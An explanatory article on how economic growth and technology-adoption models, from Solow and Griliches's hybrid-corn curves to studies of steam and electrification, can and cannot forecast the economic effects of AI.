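# Economic growth models as tools for predicting the effects of a new general-purpose technology

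## What a growth model is and what it can predict

A growth model is a set of equations that links an economy's inputs (chiefly labour and machinery) and its technology to its output over time. Economists use growth models to explain why incomes differ between countries, to project public finances decades ahead, and to estimate how a new technology will affect living standards. The many estimates for artificial intelligence (AI) differ widely. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) compares forecasts in which AI adds anywhere from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. Some theoretical models even predict output without limit.

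Most of the low forecasts come from people who think substantial AI progress is likely. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public. The average economist put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 at 61.4 percent. Even in the moderate scenario, software can do almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days. Yet the median respondent in every group expected gross domestic product (GDP), a country's total output, to grow by 2.5 percent a year, about half a point above the usual medium-run projections. Respondents also forecast the economy under fixed scenarios of AI progress, which let Karger and colleagues separate disagreement about how soon capable AI would exist from disagreement about what it would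 do to the economy. The second accounted for most of the experts' disagreement about the long run.

The same growth model can predict either modest or explosive growth, depending on its parameters. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, ran one model forward with two sets of parameters. Growth in the model reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 when the parameters match the record of US private business since 1950, but income becomes infinite around 2060 when they match the computer industry, where machines took over work unusually fast.

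### Output, capital and the residual

At the centre of a growth model is a production function: the rule for how much output given amounts of labour, capital and technology yield. Capital means equipment, buildings, software and anything else that people make in order to make something else. In the simplest version, which Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, set out for readers from outside economics, the whole economy makes a single good, and doubling both labour and capital doubles output. A common form is

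Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where Y is output, K capital, L labour and A the level of technology. The exponents come from the national accounts. If firms compete for inputs, each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output, and under this formula an input's share of total income then equals its exponent. Capital's share in the developed world has stayed near one third.

An exponent of one third means strongly diminishing returns. With eight times the machinery and the same workforce, an economy produces only twice as much. Robert Solow's 1956 model adds an equation for how capital builds up. People save a fixed fraction of output and turn it into new capital, while a fixed fraction of the old capital wears out. Suppose they save 20 percent of output, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and A and L both stay at 1. Capital then moves toward 8, where output is 2. At that level,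 the 0.4 that people save each year only replaces the 0.4 that wears out, so output stops growing. Output per worker can keep rising only if A keeps rising, and Solow assumed that it does, at a steady rate and for reasons outside the model.

Economists do not observe A directly, so they infer it by growth accounting, which splits measured growth into contributions from labour, from capital and from a remainder. If a country's output grows by 3 percent in a year while its capital grows by 3 percent and its hours of work by 1 percent, capital contributes a third of 3, or 1 point, and labour contributes two thirds of 1, or 0.67 points. The remaining 1.33 points are growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the measured quantities of labour and capital do not account for. TFP is the usual stand-in for technology, but it also includes the effects of better management and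 errors in measuring capital.

Growth accounting is arithmetic and can mislead about causes. In the Solow model, the capital in this example grew by 3 percent only because rising output kept adding to savings. If TFP growth were zero, capital growth would slow too, until output grew only as fast as the workforce, at 1 percent. The accounts therefore attribute 1.33 of the 3 points of growth to technology, but without TFP growth, output growth would eventually be 2 points lower. Two economists who agree completely about a technology can publish figures for its contribution, one 50 percent larger than the other, if one reports the first quantity and the other the second.

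### How easily one input replaces another

The formula above contains a strong assumption about how well capital can stand in for labour, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. The elasticity is the percentage by which buyers increase their use of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by 1 percent. At an elasticity of zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, an example from Trammell and Korinek, and more of one is useless without more of the other. At an infinite elasticity, buyers use whichever input is cheaper.

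A more general production function leaves the elasticity, written ε, open:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (ε − 1)/ε

The weights of one half make output equal 1 when both inputs equal 1. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, a version of the Solow formula with equal exponents. If capital rises from 1 to 1,000 while labour stays at 1, the increase in output depends on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(0.5/1,000 + 0.5), or just under 2. At an elasticity of 1, output is the square root of 1,000, about 32. At an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5 and output is (0.5 × √1,000 + 0.5)², about 266.

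| Elasticity | Output with 10% more capital | Output with 1,000 times the capital | Output with 1,000,000 times the capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.048 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.049 | 31.6 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1.049 | 266 | 250,500 |

With 10 percent more capital, the three economies differ by less than 0.2 percent of output, well within the error of national statistics. An economist with data only on modest changes could fit any of the three to the output figures about equally well, but they would predict very different effects from a large change. This explains much of the disagreement over AI.

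Income shares are a better guide to the elasticity than output is. After the thousandfold increase in capital, its owners receive 0.1 percent of all income if the elasticity is 0.5 and 97 percent if it is 2. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a later version of the same review, Trammell and Korinek (2023) put today's elasticity between labour and capital at one or below. If it is below one, capital's share should have fallen as machinery accumulated, but it did not. The standard explanation is that technology has mostly acted as though it increased the number of workers by about 2 percent a year, so effective labour kept pace with capital.

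The same arithmetic works for a single product, as in a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) about the work of the growth economist Charles Jones. The example is software, which makes up about 2 percent of the US economy. If software became free, and the elasticity of substitution between software and everything else were 0.5, even an infinite supply would raise output only to 1/0.98 of its old level, a gain of about 2 percent.

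A single elasticity for the whole economy averages over many cases, and the same machine may replace one worker and help another. Task-based models capture these differences by dividing production into tasks, which are steps narrow enough that one can ask who or what performs each. Jones and Tonetti give the example of tilling the soil, which people did first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Within a task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, and the firm picks the cheaper. If a worker at $25 an hour tills 10 plots and a machine at $60 an hour tills 20, the worker costs $2.50 a plot and the machine $3, so the firm uses the worker. If the wage rises above $30, the firm switches to the machine, even if the machine has not improved. Across tasks, however, Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity below one, because more tilling cannot make up for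 a field that nobody harvests. The tasks that improve most slowly, which economists call weak links, then limit total output.

### Level effects and growth effects

A technology can raise output once, which is a level effect, or raise the rate at which output keeps growing, which is a growth effect. In the Solow example, if people save 30 percent instead of 20, output climbs from 2 to about 2.45 and then stops, which is a level effect of 22 percent. A growth effect would require A to rise faster permanently.

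A one-time rise in the level of output and a permanent rise in its growth rate are almost impossible to tell apart over a decade. Suppose an economy would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year. One technology adds 10 percent to output, spread over ten years, and another permanently adds one percentage point to the growth rate. After ten years, both have raised output by about 10 percent. After fifty years, the first has still raised it by 10 percent and the second by 63 percent.

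What a growth model can predict depends heavily on how it represents technical progress. Solow's model is exogenous, meaning that it assumes steady progress and has no equation for the causes. In a model of endogenous growth, technology is itself a product, usually of research or experience, and an equation called the idea production function relates new knowledge to research effort and existing knowledge. In such a model, an invention that helps researchers can speed up further invention.

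Trammell and Korinek distinguish two kinds of runaway growth that this feedback can produce. In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without bound, but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output reaches infinity at a definite date, because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the next takes six months, and infinitely many fit inside two years. They point out that this is physically impossible, and treat such a result as an approximation that may hold until land, energy or some other input runs short. An infinite income "around 2060" is the same kind of approximation.

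### Arrival, spread and size

Economists reserve the term general-purpose technology for inventions with the widest effects, such as steam and electricity. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, take their definition from Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. Such a technology spreads to most sectors, keeps improving and so keeps lowering its users' costs, and makes new products and processes easier to invent. Jovanovic and Rousseau concede that most technologies meet all three conditions to some degree. The label is therefore a matter of degree, and nobody can infer a growth rate from it.

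A forecast about a general-purpose technology may concern when it arrives, how fast it spreads, or how much it adds to output where people use it. The date of arrival depends on how arrival is defined. Thomas Edison had an incandescent bulb in 1879 and a large central power station in New York by 1882, but Jovanovic and Rousseau date the start of the electrical era to 1894, when electricity supplied about one percent of the horsepower in the median manufacturing industry. Their rule is useful because it is the same for every technology. It also defines arrival as an early point in adoption, so a forecast of arrival is also a forecast of some spread.

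Most growth models take the arrival of a new technology as given. The modeller assumes that a parameter changes at some date (for instance, machines become closer substitutes for workers) and works out what follows. Trammell and Korinek do this for much of their review, but they also describe an exception. If machines that do all work can be built at some price, however high, rising wages will eventually make them worth building, even if they never get cheaper. Here the growth model itself explains why the technology arrives, but it can't predict when without a figure for the price.

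Even perfect knowledge of the technology would not be enough to predict its effect on output. Conversable Economist describes a hypothetical person in 1970 who knew that computing power would become 100 million times cheaper over the next half-century. It is hard to believe that this person would have forecast that US growth would stay at about 2 percent a year, which is roughly what happened.

Errors about how widely a technology will spread and how much it will raise output can also cancel out. Suppose one forecaster expects a technology to raise output by 20 percent wherever firms adopt it, and expects a quarter of the economy to adopt it within ten years. Another expects a gain of 10 percent and adoption by half the economy. Both therefore predict a 5 percent rise in total output. If output does rise by 5 percent, the total alone cannot show which forecaster was right about adoption and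 the gain from it.

### Fitting the past and forecasting the future

Economists usually set a model's parameters by calibration, choosing them so that the model reproduces certain facts about the past. A good fit is some evidence for the model, since many models don't fit those facts. But it is weaker evidence than a correct forecast, because the modeller already knows the facts, chooses which ones to match and over which years, and can add a parameter where the fit is poor. A forecaster has none of these advantages once the forecast is published.

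Trammell and Korinek give an example of two models that fit the same data equally well but can predict very different wages. They take a calibrated model of automation and insert two constants into its labour term, chosen so that they cancel. At an elasticity of 0.5, for example, doubling every worker's productivity changes nothing if the weight on labour in the formula is also doubled. The altered model gives the same output and wages as the original for every year in the record, and no observation made before machines become perfect substitutes for workers could favour one version over the other. If machines later do become perfect substitutes, the constants no longer cancel, and the altered model gives a wage four times as high as the original.

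More ordinary choices matter too. Jones and Tonetti's two runs match different parts of the American past, and we cannot tell from past data whether the whole economy will come to resemble its computer industry.

A growth model is therefore credible as a forecasting tool only if someone used it before the event to predict a specific quantity by a specific date, within a range narrow enough that the forecast could have been wrong. The forecast should also beat a simple extrapolation of past growth, which is hard to beat. US growth has held at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, as Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, so a forecaster who ignored every invention of the period and predicted 2 percent would have done well over most long spans. Merely matching that record does not show that a model's account of technology is useful. The model also needs to predict intermediate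 quantities correctly, such as the rate of adoption or capital's share of income, because its forecast of total growth can be right by luck.

Conditional forecasts are harder to judge. A claim about what happens once machines can do all work cannot be tested directly until they can. Before then, one can ask the modeller to state the condition precisely enough for others to recognise when it holds, and to say which measurable quantities should start to change beforehand, in which direction and by roughly when.

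## Hybrid corn and the S-shaped curve of adoption

Economists mostly model the spread of a technology separately from growth, and many of their adoption models build on a study of corn seed. Breeders make hybrid corn by crossing inbred lines, and the best crosses yield 15 to 20 percent more than the open-pollinated corn that American farmers grew before. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) asked why Iowa's farmers switched in about four years, while Alabama's started twelve years later and took twice as long.

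Griliches used the Department of Agriculture's annual estimates, from 1933 on, of the share of corn acreage under hybrid seed in 31 states and 132 smaller districts. The estimates came from postal questionnaires that about 70 percent of farmers did not return, and the department told its statisticians to use a growth curve when they were in doubt. Some of the smoothness in the data may therefore be artificial, though Griliches read the department's correspondence and thought the effect was small.

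### Fitting the curve to Iowa

In almost every area, adoption was slow at first, then fast, then slow again. Griliches summarised this S-shape with the logistic curve:

P(t) = K / (1 + exp(−(a + bt)))

P is the share of acreage under hybrid seed, t is time in years, K is the ceiling that P approaches, b sets the speed, and a moves the curve earlier or later. P grows at a rate of b × P × (1 − P/K) per year, so growth depends both on the share of acreage that has already switched and on how far that share is below the ceiling. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where P is half of K.

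For any chosen ceiling K, ln(P/(K − P)) equals the linear function a + bt, so ordinary regression gives a and b. Griliches chose K by eye, plotting each area's data on special graph paper and varying K until the points seemed to fall on a straight line. He left out observations below 5 percent or above 95 percent of the ceiling.

For Iowa, with time measured from 1940, he found K = 1 and b = 1.02, and his starting date implies that a is about 2.23. For 1935, t is −5, so a + bt is −2.87 and P is 1/(1 + e^2.87), or 5 percent. The same calculation gives 14 percent for 1936, 30 percent for 1937, 55 percent for 1938, 77 percent for 1939 and 90 percent for 1940. The recorded shares were 6 percent in 1935 and 90 percent in 1940.

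### Profits for seed companies and farmers

Griliches dated the start of adoption in each area from when it passed 10 percent of its ceiling, and he explained that date by the supply of seed. Hybrids bred for Iowa did not suit Alabama, which has a different growing season and different pests. Hybrid corn was, in his words, "an invention of a method of inventing", and breeders had to repeat the work for each region. Seed companies first entered the areas where corn was grown most densely and selling seed cost least. That is why commercial production took off in Iowa, although the breeding method that made it practical came from Connecticut.

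The statistical evidence that hybrid corn arrived earlier where corn was grown more densely is limited. Across states, the correlation between corn density and starting date was only −0.44. It strengthened to −0.82 when Griliches grouped districts by the year in which they started, but grouping averages away local differences, so the higher figure overstates how well density could have predicted a single district's starting date.

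He explained the speed and ceiling of adoption by how profitable hybrid corn was for farmers. A 20 percent increase in yield adds 8 bushels an acre on land that used to yield 40, but only 4 on land that yielded 20, while the extra cost of seed is about the same. Earlier yields and corn acreage per farm together accounted for about two thirds of the variation in speed between states, and about 70 percent of the variation in ceilings.

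Profit did much worse at explaining changes from year to year. Griliches tried to predict each year's hybrid share in Kansas from farmers' recent gains. A time trend alone accounted for about 90 percent of the variation, and adding profit raised that by only 1 to 4 percentage points.

Economists still disagree about what started the early growth in adoption. Sutch's *Adoption of Hybrid Corn* credits the droughts of 1934 and 1936 and a promotional campaign by the Department of Agriculture. Meyers and Rhode's *Yield Performance of Corn under Heat Stress* found that hybrids tolerated heat better in Iowa between 1928 and 1942, but found no such advantage in other states. The drought explanation is therefore plausible for Iowa but doubtful elsewhere. A good logistic fit can't show which explanation is right, because the curve has no variable for profit or drought.

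The farm journalist Henry A. Wallace forecast the arrival of hybrid corn in 1925, when nobody had such seed for sale. He wrote of a revolution in corn breeding: "I am certain that it will come within 10 or 15 years." Adoption in Iowa passed 10 percent about eleven years later. Wallace used no growth model, and he took part in the spread of hybrid corn himself. He founded the leading hybrid seed company in 1926 and was Secretary of Agriculture during the department's campaign.

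Griliches's forecasts of the adoption ceilings proved too low. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, expected adoption in the South to settle at 70 to 80 percent, and thought it had already settled at 30 to 60 percent in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas. Dixon (1980), in *Hybrid Corn Revisited*, refitted the curves with later data. Meyers and Rhode report that by then hybrids had passed the old ceilings and reached nearly 100 percent almost everywhere. Griliches had warned that better hybrids would raise the ceiling, but his curve could not predict by how much.

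### From seed to machines, consumer goods and countries

Edwin Mansfield applied the same method to industry in 1961. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) describes his sample as twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railways, most of which required expensive new equipment. According to Griliches, the logistic curve fitted again, and the profit from an innovation and the size of the initial investment explained most of the variation in the speed of adoption.

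In 1969, the marketing scholar Frank Bass proposed a model of first purchases of consumer goods that separates two reasons for buying. If F is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought, F grows at the rate (p + qF) × (1 − F). Here p sets the rate at which innovators buy, regardless of what others do, and q sets the rate at which imitators respond to earlier buyers. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.4, sales begin at 3 percent of the eventual market a year and reach 0.15 × 0.7, or 10.5 percent a year, once 30 percent have bought. If p is zero, the model becomes the logistic, which cannot start from zero users. Because F is a share of eventual buyers, a forecaster still has to supply the size of the market.

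In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) compared the adoption of 15 technologies across 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. They inferred these lags from the shape of each country's usage curve, since a curve that is still rising steeply suggests that adoption began recently. In a draft of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated that the lag shrinks by 4.3 years for each decade later a technology is invented. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years.

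Comin and Hobijn also include the adoption lag in a growth model, where it lowers a country's income but not its growth rate. With their parameters, a country that adopts every technology ten years later than another is about 18 percent poorer.

The fall in lags is a poor basis for extrapolation. Fink and colleagues put the average lag for the personal computer, which they date to 1973, at 14 years. If lags kept falling by 4.3 years a decade, they would reach zero for technologies invented around 2006. In their sample of 31 technologies, the lag is only 2 years for fourth-generation mobile networks, but it is 37 years for electric cars and 56 for solar cells. The figure for mobile networks is also based on how many people live within range of a signal, whether or not they use it.

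### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

Well below its ceiling, K, a logistic curve is almost exponential, and K has little effect on its path. In that range, a slightly higher speed can make up for a much lower ceiling. Both curves in this table start at 1 percent.

| Year | Ceiling 25%, b = 0.55 | Ceiling 100%, b = 0.50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 6.8% | 6.9% |
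| 6 | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| 8 | 19.3% | 35.5% |
| 10 | 22.8% | 60.0% |
| 12 | 24.2% | 80.3% |

For the first four years, the curves stay within 0.2 percentage points of each other, which is less than the error in most surveys. They separate only as the lower curve nears its inflection point, just before year 6, and by year 12 one is more than three times as high as the other. The ceiling is easier to estimate after the inflection point, since it is twice the adoption level at which growth peaked, but by then half of the adoption has already happened.

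### Generative AI in 2025 and 2026

The US Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of firms every two weeks about their use of AI, both generative AI (programs that produce text, images or code on request) and older kinds. According to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17 and 20 percent of firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. TechInformed, reporting on a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, gives just over 21 percent for the second quarter of 2026.

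The Census Bureau's figures on AI adoption are comparable only over short periods because the survey question changed. The bureau used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services", but since November 2025 it has asked about AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Adoption was around 9 percent in mid-2025 and later doubled, but it is impossible to tell from these figures alone how much of the increase came from the new wording.

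Suppose the share was 18 percent in mid-December 2025 and 21 percent five months later. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 30 percent and b = 1.06 fits both points exactly, and so does one with a ceiling of 100 percent and b = 0.46. Six months after the second point, the two curves give 24 and 25 percent, but by May 2031 they give 30 and 73 percent. More observations will help distinguish between them only if the ceiling stays constant.

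Firms' plans have recently been a good guide to AI adoption over short periods. In late 2023, according to TechInformed, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 percent. At the end of 2025, just over 20 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and the actual share was very close to that. Six-month plans give almost no information, however, about the ceiling, which is the share of firms that will eventually use AI.

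The measured level of adoption also depends on whether one counts firms, employment or individuals. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Those firms had 32 percent of employment, because large firms use AI more. In a survey of individuals, about 41 percent used generative AI for work in November 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026).

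None of these shares measures how much people use AI. Griliches's share did, in a way, measure how much farmers used hybrids, because he counted acres. Almost no Iowa farmer planted all of his corn with hybrids at first, and one who tried them on a tenth of his land added only that tenth to the total. In the Census Bureau's figure, a firm that uses AI for one minor task counts as much as a firm of the same size that uses it everywhere. If the 41 percent of workers who use generative AI did so for 5 percent of their hours, it would be involved in about 2 percent of all working time. If they did so for half of their hours, that figure would be about 20 percent, with no change in the adoption rate. Estimating output from an adoption rate therefore requires an assumption about how much adopters use AI.

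Intensity of use also need not follow an S-curve. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the spread of technologies does not follow a logistic curve when the measure includes how heavily adopters use them. Electricity use per firm, for example, can keep growing after every firm has electricity. Heavy use may also come long after first use if firms must reorganise, as factories did around electric motors.

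Generative AI is improving as it spreads, which can raise both the speed and the ceiling of adoption. On the curve with a ceiling of 30 percent, adoption at 21 percent is past the inflection point and rising by 6.7 points a year. If a better product doubled the ceiling to 60 percent and b stayed the same, growth would jump to 14.5 points a year. A forecaster who had taken the earlier slowdown for saturation would be badly wrong, as Griliches was about the western plains. AI may change faster than hybrid corn did, so a ceiling based on what today's systems can do may be out of date within a year or two.

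Four decades later, in his introduction to *R&D and Productivity*, Griliches (1998) was "not entirely happy" with a curve that depends on time alone. He recalled trying a model in which adoption depended directly on profit, and therefore on the rising quality and falling price of the seed. That model had failed on the Kansas data, but he later used a version of it for fertiliser, treating growing use as a delayed response to a falling price. For AI, such a model would allow the ceiling to change, but the forecaster would first have to predict how good the systems will become and what they will cost.

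## Steam engines, electric motors and the theory of general-purpose technologies

An adoption curve shows how widely people use a technology, but not how much more they produce with it. Growth accounting can estimate that gain after the event. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts used it to study the steam engine and found that steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth until after 1830, more than 60 years after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Economists had long associated Watt's engine with a rapid transformation of the British economy.

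### Steam power in Britain

Crafts estimated how many percentage points steam added each year to the growth of output per worker:

contribution = (income share × growth of steam power per worker) + (output share × growth of TFP in steam power)

The first product covers the growing number of engines, and the second covers the falling cost of their power. Between 1870 and 1910, the owners of steam engines earned 2.2 percent of national income, and steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year. More engines therefore added 0.022 × 3.9, or about 0.09 percentage points a year.

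For the second product, Crafts calculated a social saving, the difference between the cost of supplying something with an old version of a technology and with a new one. In 1900 prices, a horsepower cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. By the end of the period Britain used 9.66 million steam horsepower, which would have cost about £38 million more at the 1870 rate. This saving was 1.84 percent of GDP, or about 0.05 points a year over forty years, which brought the total contribution of stationary steam engines to 0.14 points a year.

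Crafts made similar estimates for railways and steamships. The table gives the contributions in percentage points a year.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

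Compounded, steam's annual contributions had raised output per worker by only about 1 percent by 1830, but by 29 percent by 1910. The largest annual contribution came roughly 80 years after Watt's engine.

Steam power was slow to affect the economy because it stayed expensive for a long time. In 1830 Britain had 160,000 horsepower from steam, no more than it had from water. Watt's engines worked at low pressure and burned about 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower each hour, while the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century burned about 5. Cornish engineers built high-pressure engines early in the century because coal was expensive in Cornwall. In Lancashire, where coal was cheap, these engines were not profitable in cotton mills until a better boiler appeared in the early 1840s.

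Extrapolating from early progress would have failed to predict the later cost of steam power. The annual cost of one horsepower fell from £33.5 in 1760, for a pre-Watt engine, to £20.4 in 1800. It was still £20.4 in 1830, then fell to £8 by 1870.

The estimates depend on what counts as steam technology. In a working paper, Crafts (2003) left out steamships and put the contribution for 1870–1910 at 0.21 points, so including them raised the figure by half. Both versions leave out spillovers, meaning gains in other industries beyond the savings on power and transport. Crafts thinks spillovers were negligible before 1850, since inventors had developed the main advances in textile machinery for other sources of power, and canals already served Birmingham and Manchester. Later spillovers may have been substantial. The Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, gave a steadier flow of power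 and helped manufacturers concentrate production. Counting these later gains would increase steam's estimated contribution and make the delay more pronounced.

Growth accounting cannot show how the British economy would have grown without steam. Investors would have spent some of the money that went into steam on other things, perhaps water wheels and canals. Crafts notes that estimating this would require a separate and much harder model.

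### Electric motors in American factories

In 1990 the economist Paul David compared the computer with the dynamo, a machine that turns mechanical energy into electricity. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* recounts that he wanted to explain why computers had spread without a visible gain in productivity. He argued that factories had also needed decades to make good use of electricity.

In a factory powered by steam, a central engine turned heavy overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. Many factories at first added electric motors to this system without replacing it. In group drive, each motor turned a section of shafting that served several machines. In unit drive, which spread in the 1920s, each machine had its own motor.

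David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe how unit drive brought factories gains well beyond the saving in energy. Without overhead shafts, builders could put up lighter, single-storey buildings. Managers could arrange machines in the order of production, so materials moved through faster, and they could alter one department without stopping the whole plant.

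Owners had good reason to wait, because their old factories still worked. Suppose a product costs $6 a unit to make in an existing factory and $4 in a new electric one, but building any new factory adds $3 a unit. The owner keeps the old factory, because $6 is less than $7. When it wears out, the choice is between $7 for an electric factory and $9 for another of the old type, so the owner switches. A technology can therefore be better for every new factory and still spread only as fast as old ones wear out. Another reason to wait was that electricity from large power stations didn't become much cheaper until after 1914.

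Steam engines still supplied about 80 percent of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories around 1900, according to Devine (1983). David and Wright put the share supplied by electric motors at just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929, about 45 years after a factory first used one.

Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about thirty years, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Capital per unit of output also fell in nearly all industries, and fell more where electrification had gone further, as one would expect if unit drive saved on buildings and equipment.

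Even so, electricity was probably not the only cause. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and hourly industrial wages, adjusted for inflation, were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers became more selective and tried to keep their workers longer. Henry Ford's assembly methods spread during the same years. David and Wright think that these changes and electrification reinforced each other, which makes it very hard to separate their effects.

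By the end of the 1930s, electric power was about as widespread in British factories as in American ones, but the gain in productivity was much smaller in Britain.

| Country | TFP growth in manufacturing before the First World War | TFP growth in manufacturing after it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 0.7% a year (1889–1909) | 5.3% a year (1919–1929) |
| Britain | 0.6% a year (1873–1913) | 1.9% a year (1924–1937) |

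David and Wright attribute part of the difference to schooling. American employers could hire high-school graduates who learned new routines easily, while Britain's apprenticeships were declining without an adequate replacement. British manufacturers had also lost export markets. A forecaster who knew exactly how far electric motors would spread in both countries could still have been badly wrong about productivity in one of them.

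The surge was also much smaller outside manufacturing. Over the decade, TFP rose by 76 percent in manufacturing but by about 22 percent, or 2 percent a year, in the private economy as a whole.

### Why makers and users invest too little

Two formal models offer explanations for this history of slow adoption and late gains. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's 1995 article, *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?*, concerns the incentives of the firms that make and use a technology. For example, a motor maker chooses the quality of its electric motors, and manufacturers choose how much to spend on redesigning their factories. Better motors make redesign more valuable, and redesigned factories make it more profitable to improve motors. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call this innovational complementarity.

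A simplified numerical version shows the consequences. Let z be the quality of the motor and T the amount of redesign in one user industry. Suppose their total benefit is

G = 2z + 2T + zT

and that the maker pays z² for quality while the users pay T² for redesign. The term zT is the complementarity, since a higher z raises the benefit of each unit of T. The benefit net of both costs is greatest when z and T are both 2.

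Now suppose the price of motors divides the benefit equally between the two sides. Taking T as given, the maker maximises G/2 − z² by choosing z = (2 + T)/4. By the same reasoning, the users choose T = (2 + z)/4. Both equations hold only when z = T = 2/3. Each side invests a third of the ideal amount because it pays all of its own costs but receives half of the benefit.

The complementarity makes the shortfall worse. Without the term zT, each side would invest 1/2 when the ideal is 1. With it, low investment by the users also reduces the maker's reward for better motors, and low investment by the maker reduces the users' reward.

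The problem grows when the technology has more uses. If a second, identical industry also buys motors, the ideal becomes z = 6 and T = 4 in each industry, because each improvement in the motor now serves both. The actual choices rise only to about z = 1.43 and T = 0.86. When one industry redesigns its factories, it gives the maker a reason to improve the motor, which also benefits the other industry, but neither industry takes that benefit into account.

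This model gives a plausible reason why the most widely useful technologies may develop more slowly than they could. It is much less useful for forecasting, because it compares actual investment with an ideal level that nobody can observe and does not predict when the gains will arrive.

### Why output may fall first

The second model, from Helpman and Trajtenberg's *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (drafted in 1994, published in 1998), deals with timing. It assumes that a new general-purpose technology arrives from time to time, and that firms can't use it productively until others have developed enough components for it. A dynamo, for instance, is of little use in a factory without suitable motors and wiring. In the model, each worker either produces goods or develops new components.

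For one convenient value of the parameter that governs how easily components replace each other, output in the model is

Q = λ × n × X

where λ is the productivity of the technology, n the number of different components that exist for it, and X the number of workers in production. Suppose 100 workers use an old technology with λ = 1 and 100 components, and so produce 10,000 units. Then a technology with λ = 2 arrives, and nobody has yet made components for it. If 20 workers leave production to develop 10 components a year, the model goes through these steps:

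1. Output falls at once to 1 × 100 × 80, or 8,000, because fewer people are producing.
2. For five years, firms keep using the old technology, since 2 × n remains below 100 until the new one has 50 components. Output stays at 8,000.
3. After five years, firms switch. Each further year of research adds 10 components and therefore 1,600 units of output.
4. Output passes its original level after about six years and three months, and reaches 16,000 after ten years.

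The delay depends on quantities that a forecaster would not know. If the researchers develop only 5 components a year, firms switch after ten years instead of five. If the new technology has λ = 4, firms need only 25 components and, at the original pace, switch after two and a half years. Nobody in 1882 could have counted the components that an electric factory would need, and even in retrospect it is unclear what counts as one component.

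The initial 20 percent fall in output is also unrealistic. In the model, output falls by the share of workers who leave production, but research and development accounts for only about 3 percent of US GDP. The fall would be noticeable only if development also included retraining workers and reorganising firms. Statisticians would record a smaller fall if they counted that effort as investment, a point that the later theory of the productivity J-curve develops.

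*Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1996) presents a later version of the theory, in which industries adopt the technology one after another. Each adoption produces its own cycle of slow and fast growth, and a period of sustained growth follows. The theory therefore does not always predict a single fall and recovery, and a modeller with enough freedom over the order and size of the cycles could fit very different histories.

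### The historical test

Both pairs of economists already knew how electrification had turned out when they built their models, so other technologies provide a better test.

The history of steam power fits the predicted delay but not the predicted slump. In 1830 steam made up only about 1.5 percent of Britain's capital stock, according to Crafts, so installing it could hardly have held back the whole economy. Its estimated contribution in the early decades was tiny but positive. If the main textile inventions did not depend on steam, then for much of its early history steam also lacked a defining feature of a general-purpose technology, the ability to prompt inventions elsewhere.

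The end of the steam age is also a problem for the theory. Steam's overall contribution fell by about 0.1 points a year after 1870, which is too little to explain a major slowdown in British growth. Some economists had suggested that growth slowed in the late nineteenth century because steam's potential was exhausted and electricity was not yet ready, but Crafts found that the contribution of additional steam engines to industrial output per worker was still rising, from 0.18 points a year in 1830–1870 to 0.39 in 1870–1910.

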